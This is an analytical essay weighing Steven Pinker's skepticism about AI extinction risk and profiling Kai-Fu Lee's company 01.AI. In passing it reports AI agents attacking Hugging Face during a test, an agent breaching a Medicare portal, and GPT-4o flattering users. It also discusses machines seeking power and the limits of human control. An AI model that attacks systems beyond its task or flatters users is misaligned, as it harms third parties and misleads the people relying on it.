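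The argument shows that power would be useful to a machine, but it doesn't show that the machine will pursue it. A system with a small task and a deadline gains almost nothing from seizing a data center, and its makers may succeed in training it not to. A machine has more reason to seek power when its goals are more open-ended and its chance of success is higher. Aaronson thought Pinker was unwilling to consider an AI with a very broad goal and wide freedom to act, and asked how anyone could be confident that no organization would ever release one.

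Pinker's remark to Quillette does not answer this argument, because it is about which goals engineers program into a machine, not what the machine would need to do to achieve them. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, a forum discussion, one reader complained that Pinker had debated the subject for years without showing any familiarity with instrumental convergence. When Shermer (2026) interviewed Pinker in November 2026, in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, one of the advertised questions was still whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power.

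Pinker also argued that a machine with a motive would still fail. He told Quillette that no system could work out from first principles how to achieve world domination or outsmart eight billion people. This is a serious reply, but it makes his reassurance depend on AI being too weak to win. Every increase in its abilities therefore matters, and Pinker has a poor record of forecasting those increases.

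### Engineers and opaque machines

In 2018 Pinker trusted engineers to test an AI before giving it control of anything important. He also considered weighing conflicting goals part of intelligence, and in the Quillette interview he called a machine that exterminated humanity to eliminate cancer "artificially stupid".

But he granted that a single deep-learning network trained to reach one goal might be this stupid. Such a network's methods are spread over billions of connections, and nobody can make sense of them. He thought hybrid systems were more plausible, an argument he credited to Marcus. Engineers could read a hybrid's goals and constraints and tell it what not to do. The leading companies have since added tools and conventional programs to their models, but the networks at the center remain opaque, so Pinker's reassurance applies mostly to systems the companies have not built.

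Safety engineering also tends to follow accidents. American electrical codes did not require new bathrooms to have ground-fault interrupters, which cut off the current before a shock can kill, until 1975. Pinker told Aaronson that AI's real dangers, such as unemployment, unfair sorting of people and deception, would each need their own mixture of policies and patches, as fires and drownings do. That approach is sensible for failures that leave people able to learn from them, but less reassuring for failures that don't. Testing is also only safe if engineers can contain what they are testing, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

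### Long chains and the cost of alarm

In early 2023 Pinker discussed AI doom by email with the writer Richard Hanania, who had written an article on diminishing returns to intelligence. Hanania says in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence* that the exchange helped shape his thinking. Pinker's harshest criticism is in a passage from the exchange quoted in *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. He wrote that discussions of the AI threat were "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, psychology, the history of technology and "real AI".

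He blamed a habit of starting with a couple of assumptions and adding one doubtful step after another until the conclusion was far from plausible. If ten things can happen tomorrow, he argued, and each can lead to ten more, and each of those to another ten, there are already a thousand possible outcomes, and nobody should be confident in any one of them. He saw the same habit in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. He thought parts of it had "jumped the shark" in moving from malaria prevention to plans for filling the galaxy with uploaded minds. He told Quillette that he still endorsed the movement's founding principle, but that AI doomerism was "a bad turn".

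This is a good argument against planning for the distant future in detail, and against believing any particular story of how AI kills everyone. It is weaker against the general worry, because many paths can lead to the same result. A chess champion will predictably beat a beginner, even though nobody can predict the moves. People disagree about whether humans would be in the beginner's position, and counting the branches does not settle that.

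The charge about "real AI" has also held up poorly. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance to human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. These researchers know how AI works, though they may all be wrong about the risk.

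Pinker's last argument is that alarm itself does harm. In a passage of *Enlightenment Now* reproduced by *A Detailed Critique of One Section*, he cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought their way of life would probably end within a century also agreed that the future looked so grim that they had to focus on looking after themselves and those they loved. By 2023 he was speaking of a "crippling burden of extinction anxiety" that was driving young people to despair. The survey does not show that fear makes people selfish, since gloomy people may be more likely to agree with both statements. *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018) raised a more basic objection, that his complaint about wasted resources assumes the risk is not serious.

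### The quarrel of autumn 2026

Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, recounted how Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Hubinger's estimate of the odds of extinction set off weeks of alarming headlines in September 2026. On 20 September Alexander, annoyed by Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, he called such debates a spectator sport that rewards clever insults and depends on who buys the tickets, and said that bets should be about predictions people can verify (Pinker, 2026). He praised Alexander's integrity but called most doomer scenarios "preposterous", beginning with the machine that turns human bodies into paper clips. According to the letter's subtitle, however, the dangers of AI are real.

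He returned to the subject at much greater length in November. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) begins with one of the endings of *AI 2027*, which Alexander helped write. In that ending, a superintelligent AI releases biological weapons in major cities and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker jokes that 2027, which the writers had called their most likely year, was about six weeks away. This is slightly unfair, because the killing in their story takes place in mid-2030.

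Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at one in five to one in three. Pinker dismissed such numbers as "moods with decimal points", according to Robbins's parody *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026). Robbins fairly observes that both men think AI is dangerous and needs regulation, and that neither wants to ban it. Pinker has a point about the numbers, but he also had no calculation behind his own word, "infinitesimal".

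Pinker's essay opens with an imaginary massacre rather than the year's real incidents. Two days before his September letter, Quillette had published Korman's (2026) *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, about an incident in which an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare portal. Korman argued that the real danger was mundane and that AI companies' fixation on a "machine god" was making it worse. Pinker's 2022 account of AI risk leads to much the same conclusion, since a breach is a particular failure that engineers can investigate and patch. The attack on Hugging Face fits less well with his account of motivation, because OpenAI had not given its agents the goal of attacking the platform and they did not need a lust for domination to do it. But the attack was still very far from human extinction, which is the claim Pinker has always disputed.

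## Kai-Fu Lee as founder of the AI company 01.AI

Lee founded 01.AI in Beijing in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. He took its Chinese name from a passage in the *Tao Te Ching* in which one thing gives rise to all others. In *AI Superpowers*, he had written that AGI was decades or even centuries away, but in May 2026 he told his staff that it would reshape every industry and that the company's purpose was to make it "accessible and beneficial to everyone". The Chinese business site Huxiu published the speech in *零一万物三周年内部讲话* (2026).

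01.AI trained its own language models for about twenty months and then largely stopped. It now adapts other companies' models for business customers.

### Yi-34B and Yi-Lightning

In November 2023 the company released Yi-34B, an open-weight model with 34 billion parameters that worked in Chinese and English. It topped a Hugging Face ranking of open-weight models, ahead of some much larger ones. By then investors, including Alibaba's cloud division, valued 01.AI at more than $1 billion. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *IPO丨AI六小虎零一萬物謀明年香港上市* reports that the company passed that valuation within six months of its founding.

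Days after the release, the developer Eric Hartford pointed out that Yi-34B had the same design as Meta's Llama, except that 01.AI had renamed two of the tensors, or blocks of parameters. Like many other developers, 01.AI had used Meta's published design but trained its own parameters from scratch. The renaming was harder to defend, because it hid that the design was Meta's and meant that software written for Llama would not run Yi-34B without changes. 01.AI called the renaming an oversight and restored the original names.

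Yi-Lightning followed in October 2024 and reached sixth place on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Lee said that training it had taken about 2,000 Nvidia chips and $3 million, compared with an estimated $80 million to $100 million for GPT-4. The comparison overstates 01.AI's efficiency, because GPT-4 was by then a year and a half old and AI developers had since learned cheaper methods. The $3 million also covered only the training run, not salaries or earlier failed experiments.

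### Why Lee stopped

On 2 January 2025, 01.AI announced that most of its pretraining and computing-infrastructure staff would move to Alibaba. 01.AI stopped trying to build the largest models.

In *对话李开复*, an interview with Song (2026) for Huxiu, Lee explained the decision as a commercial calculation. He called building general-purpose models a "resource war" that only a few companies could win. He had asked himself how much money it would take to come first, and how likely 01.AI was to succeed. The alternatives also looked poor, because large internet companies controlled access to consumers and most business customers wanted small projects, such as a customer-service program that might replace ten people without making the company more competitive.

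01.AI gave up pretraining as too expensive just after training a good model for $3 million. One cheap run does not keep a company competitive, because it has to pay for the next model, and the experiments before that, while its rivals do the same. If a small team can train a good model for a few million dollars, so can its rivals, and none of them can charge much for it. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had set off a price war in May 2024 by offering a capable model very cheaply, and Alibaba and others cut their prices in response.

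Stanciuc (2026), in *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure*, writes that Lee conceded the race after DeepSeek. That is right only if "DeepSeek" refers to the models released before DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-V3, with a reported training cost of under $6 million, came out a week before the Alibaba announcement. R1, the reasoning model that astonished American companies, came out on 20 January 2025, eighteen days after the announcement. R1 confirmed a decision Lee had already made, and it gave 01.AI a strong open-weight model to adapt.

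Lee later said that a third of the desks were empty at the worst point in the following months, and that hardly anyone clapped when he explained the new strategy at a staff meeting. In the May 2026 speech, he recalled refusing a friend's advice to cut the staff to ten and live off the remaining money for a decade or more.

### What 01.AI sells

Lee now calls 01.AI the Palantir of China. Palantir is an American software company that began by combining data for military and intelligence agencies and later did the same for businesses. Suppose that an egg producer wants to know why its profits have fallen. On Palantir's pattern, the work would go roughly like this:

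1. Engineers visit the farms and offices and find the records, which may be in one system for the health of the hens, another for feed and a spreadsheet for sales.
2. They build an ontology, a map that defines flocks, suppliers and orders, shows how these are related, and records who may decide what.
3. They connect a language model to the map. 01.AI uses Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Zhipu's GLM.
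4. A manager can then ask a question that draws on all the records at once. The model can also propose an action, such as changing the feed, and the system checks whether the company's rules allow it.

01.AI works with poultry through a joint venture with the Thai conglomerate CP Group. Lee told Song that many people liked DeepSeek on their phones but found little use for it at work, because a model is like a brilliant new graduate who knows nothing about the company. The ontology is supposed to supply that knowledge.

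In July 2026, 01.AI launched three products, for chief executives, sales directors and investors. In TMTPost's *李开复亮出“中国版Palantir”底牌*, Lee said that engineers still have to adapt them to each customer, which makes them unsuitable for small companies. He also said that, unlike people, AI is not embarrassed to point out a boss's mistakes. This is optimistic, because language models often tell users what they want to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered people too much.

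Two months after the launch, 01.AI stopped offering model trials and access through its public platform, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment* (2026).

### Orders, revenue and Lee's reputation

In 2025, 01.AI took orders worth 500 million yuan (about $70 million) and had audited revenue of 250 million yuan. By May 2026 it had more than 1.5 billion yuan in orders. Lee expected the company to break even in one quarter of 2027, which he said would make it the first Chinese company of its kind to do so.

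Lee also plans to list the company in Hong Kong in 2027, after another round of private investment. Chang (2026), in *01.AI targets Hong Kong IPO in 2027 with enterprise AI pivot*, also reports that he first has to dismantle the offshore holding structure through which he set it up. On 28 October 2026, state-backed investors from Hangzhou and its Linping district agreed to invest hundreds of millions of yuan. In return, 01.AI will move its headquarters to Linping and build a base there to help businesses adopt AI. Because a district government also wants employers, the investment is only partly a judgment that 01.AI will make money.

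Huxiu's profile *李开复为零一万物讲新故事* (2026), reprinted that July, argues that 01.AI's main asset is Lee himself. Besides running Google in China, he founded Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing and has advised several governments, so chief executives agree to meet him. At 65, he met more than a hundred of them in a year, and he told Song that 10 to 15 percent of such approaches led to a sale. The profile compares 01.AI to a consulting firm that depends on one famous partner, whose clients trust him rather than the firm and may leave if he does.

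Lee answered this at the July launch. He admitted that his contacts had given 01.AI an advantage at first, but said that the company had since learned what its customers have in common and built that into its products. His staff now handle most approaches without him. As evidence that the products work, 01.AI reported that its own orders had grown fivefold since it began using them. But Lee was visiting chief executives around the world in the same period, so it is unclear whether the products or his visits brought in the customers.

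According to the profile, only half of the orders for 2025 became revenue that year. Some of the gap may be timing, since a company that signs a two-year contract in December will record most of the income later. It could also mean that custom work is slow to deliver and to bring in cash. SenseTime, a leading Chinese AI company of the 2010s, did many such projects and lost 4.3 billion yuan in 2024 on revenue of 3.8 billion. 01.AI will look more like Palantir if customers renew without a visit from Lee and each new project needs fewer engineers than the last.

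### Does implementation matter more than invention?

*AI Superpowers* argued that implementation matters more than invention. By that reasoning, Lee should perhaps never have trained his own models. He would reply that Yi-34B was a kind of implementation, because it combined a published American design with good data and careful engineering. Even so, he lost to companies that had more money to train models.

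His account of the egg producer's problem supports the book. Even a capable model does little for a business without information about it, and someone has to do the tedious work of connecting the two. Kruer's argument about specifications supports the same conclusion.

But the age of discovery was not over in 2018. Large language models, and then reasoning models, gave companies new methods to implement, and a company that had spent five years applying the methods of 2018 would have had to replace much of its work. Lee concedes part of this. Ganglani (2026), in *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%*, quotes him saying that language models and agents had advanced "faster than my prediction".

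Investors have also valued companies that kept training models much more highly. Zhipu and MiniMax, two of 01.AI's early rivals, listed in Hong Kong in early 2026 and were soon worth more than 100 billion yuan each. In October, Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (2026) reported a $50 billion valuation for Moonshot AI, another early rival. These valuations are forecasts and could be wrong, as Marcus thinks such valuations usually are. Still, they are evidence that other companies could succeed in the business Lee left, even though he did not think 01.AI could.

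The implementers also depend on the inventors. 01.AI can use DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM because their makers publish the parameters. If those companies kept their best models private, 01.AI would have to pay for access or fall behind.

### Has China gained?

The book's second claim was that an age of implementation would favor China. Lee still believes this, in a modified form. Ifeng's *李开复：中国AI将赢得全球覆盖战* (2026), a Chinese summary of an interview he gave to Bloomberg, reports his prediction that Chinese companies will win the contest for global reach. He compares OpenAI and Anthropic to Apple, which makes the best phone and charges a lot for it, and Chinese companies to Google, whose Android system runs on cheaper phones and has far more users. He says Chinese companies charge a third of the price for models that match the best available six months ago, and that these are good enough for most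 people in developing countries.

*China isn't trying to beat the U.S. at AI* (Leung, 2026), an excerpt from Leung's book with Joe Ngai, similarly contrasts Silicon Valley's bets on AGI with China's effort to use AI in industry. The comparison with Android is imperfect, however, because Google can give Android away and earn money from advertising and its app store, whereas a company that gives away a model needs some other source of income. China could therefore supply most of the world's AI and earn little from it.

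The book presented China as the natural home of implementation, but about half of 01.AI's revenue comes from abroad, and Lee told Song that China was the harder market. Chinese companies tend to choose the lowest bidder and are less willing to pay for software by subscription. Lee now finds customers in Kazakhstan and the Middle East readier to pay for implementation. He expects business AI to take off in China once chief executives take charge of it, customers pay for results, the benefits become larger and easier to measure, and installation gets much cheaper, but not all of that has happened.

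### Three myths about Chinese AI

In a November 2026 interview, Lee told Fortune that Americans misunderstand China's AI companies in three ways (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’*).

Lee said that Chinese companies want profits, and that the first mistake is to think they mainly want to win a race to AGI. He granted that the United States was "way ahead" in making breakthroughs, but said nobody should doubt that Chinese companies would find a way to make money. He cited Pinduoduo, Meituan and ByteDance, whose business models people had also doubted. These examples are weak evidence because he picked companies that survived. In his speech to staff in May, he also described AGI as a lifelong dream, which shows that a founder can want both profits and AGI.

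Lee also denied that open-weight models are part of a government plan. He said competition explains them, and that Chinese companies are "venture funded just like the American companies". Fortune's reporter added that investors with government ties had taken part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, and that President Xi Jinping had called for an independent AI system. Two weeks before the article appeared, 01.AI had announced an investment from Hangzhou, which does not fit Lee's description of how Chinese companies raise money. He may still be right that nobody in Beijing ordered DeepSeek to publish its models, since the state can fund a company without directing it.

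The third supposed myth is that American limits on chip exports are the main reason Chinese models use so little computing power. Lee thinks Chinese companies are frugal by habit. In the same interview, though, he said the limits had shaped their strategy of building good models with fewer resources. Both explanations could be true, and they would be hard to separate, because any company that cannot buy more chips will be careful with the ones it has.

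Lee estimated that Chinese open-weight models were 6 to 12 months behind the leading American ones. Narayanan and Kapoor, who have no commercial stake in this market, also estimated that open models were months behind closed ones.

### Jobs

Lee's main worry about AI is still unemployment. In 2019 he predicted that AI could displace about 40 percent of the world's jobs within 15 years. On 2 December 2026 he called that "a very conservative estimate", according to Ganglani. He thought analysis, strategy and brainstorming were most vulnerable, along with much of the work of carrying out plans.

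Ganglani compared this with a September report by the McKinsey Global Institute, which projects that about 36 million American jobs will disappear by 2035 while 41 million new ones appear. Thirty-six million is roughly a fifth of American jobs, or half of Lee's conservative figure. The report also finds that only about one displaced worker in seven will have a smooth path to a new job. Lee justified his higher estimate by pointing to what AI can do, and there is very good evidence that AI has improved faster than he expected. But he offered no new evidence about how quickly employers will act on that improvement.

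Lee wants governments to tax the wealth that AI creates and give it to people who lose their jobs. He pointed out that poor countries would have no "AI tycoons" to tax. Rich countries might have fewer than he expects. If competition and free models keep prices low, much of the wealth will go to the companies that use AI and to their customers, so a tax on AI companies alone would miss it. As in 2018, he expects job growth to come from work that depends on human contact. According to Ifeng, he also thinks people should be able to work fewer hours.

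### Weapons, misuse and control

Before ChatGPT, Lee also wrote about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. In a 2021 essay for The Atlantic, adapted from his book *AI 2041*, he called them the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms. He feared they would be cheap enough for terrorists and would start an arms race without the deterrence that restrains nuclear powers. He considered requiring a person to approve every attack or banning the weapons internationally, but saw problems with both.

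Lee's fear of cheap weapons is hard to reconcile with his enthusiasm for open-weight models. The comparison with Android is about price and reach, but a low price attracts criminals as well as farmers in poor countries.

Lee's remarks in 2026 on whether people can control AI were mostly about managing it. At a book event in Beijing in August, a reporter asked him what people could do once AI was far more intelligent than they are. He answered that many paths would remain open, beginning with learning to manage AI, according to Sina's *李开复：AI时代，人的优势在“右脑”* (2026). In December he said that AI has a "fatal flaw" because it cannot be held accountable, since nobody can punish a machine by unplugging it. He said every important task therefore needs a person who directs the AI and answers to the company's board for the result.

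This is a sensible rule for a business, because it stops managers from blaming the software, but it would not keep a very capable AI under control. In the same interview Lee described adding "10,000 AI workers, each with IQ 300" to a company. One person could not check all their work, and would be accountable for decisions he did not understand. OpenAI was fully answerable for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but took days to find out about the attack.

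In 2018, Lee's reassurance about AGI depended on it being far off. He now runs 01.AI, which aims to spread AGI, so he needs a different argument that it will be safe, and appointing a responsible manager is not enough.

Lee has been more specific about dependence on foreign technology, telling Song that many governments fear being dominated if other countries own the models, data and software they rely on. 01.AI offers these governments "sovereign AI", meaning systems they control. Lee also sits on a council that advises Kazakhstan on AI. Running an open-weight model on a government's own computers reduces the danger, because no supplier can switch it off, but the government would still depend on foreign engineers to maintain it.

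When a journalist at the July launch asked how Chinese AI companies should take part in global governance, Lee talked mainly about demand for 01.AI's services in countries that American companies neglect. But he also promised that 01.AI would not move customers' data across borders, and said the company would get no orders otherwise.

Lee also sells AI that employees might reasonably call surveillance, one of the harms of generative AI on Marcus's list. He has described using it at 01.AI to read meetings, identify key employees and flag who may be about to resign. He presents this as a way for chief executives to see through layers of management.

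### Lee's commercial interest

Much of what Lee says about AI would help 01.AI if people believed it. Chief executives who expect AI to replace nearly half of all jobs will want help before their competitors get it, and Lee has told them they must transform their companies or be crushed by someone who does. Governments that fear foreign control may buy sovereign AI. In the subtitle of his latest book, which the People's Daily's *靠什么赢在AI时代* (2026) reviewed, Lee promises benefits to "CEOs, organizations and individuals". Chief executives are also his customers.

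Wilkins (2026), in *Chinese Boss Says AI Will Replace Over 40 Percent of All Jobs*, mentions the charge that American executives' warnings are marketing for American models, and notes that Lee is speaking from outside the United States. Lee doesn't share the motive to promote American models, but he still has a motive to promote AI in general because he sells it too.

As with Hubinger's warning, a motive does not make the claim false. Lee was warning about jobs five years before he founded 01.AI, so the company cannot be why he started, though he was already investing in AI start-ups. Some of his remarks also don't obviously benefit him. He gains little from saying that America leads in breakthroughs, and a tax on AI wealth might one day fall on him. But these remarks do him little harm, because 01.AI no longer competes to make breakthroughs and does not yet have profits to tax.

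Lee's actions are only slightly easier to interpret. He may have given up pretraining because he believed implementation mattered more, or because he was running out of affordable options. His silence about human extinction doesn't reveal what he thinks either. He may consider it unlikely or think that discussing it is bad for business, or interviewers may have asked him about other things.

The planned listing should provide better evidence, at least about the business, because a prospectus has to contain audited accounts and describe the company's main risks. Directors can also face penalties for misleading investors, while no one is penalized for a wrong forecast about jobs.
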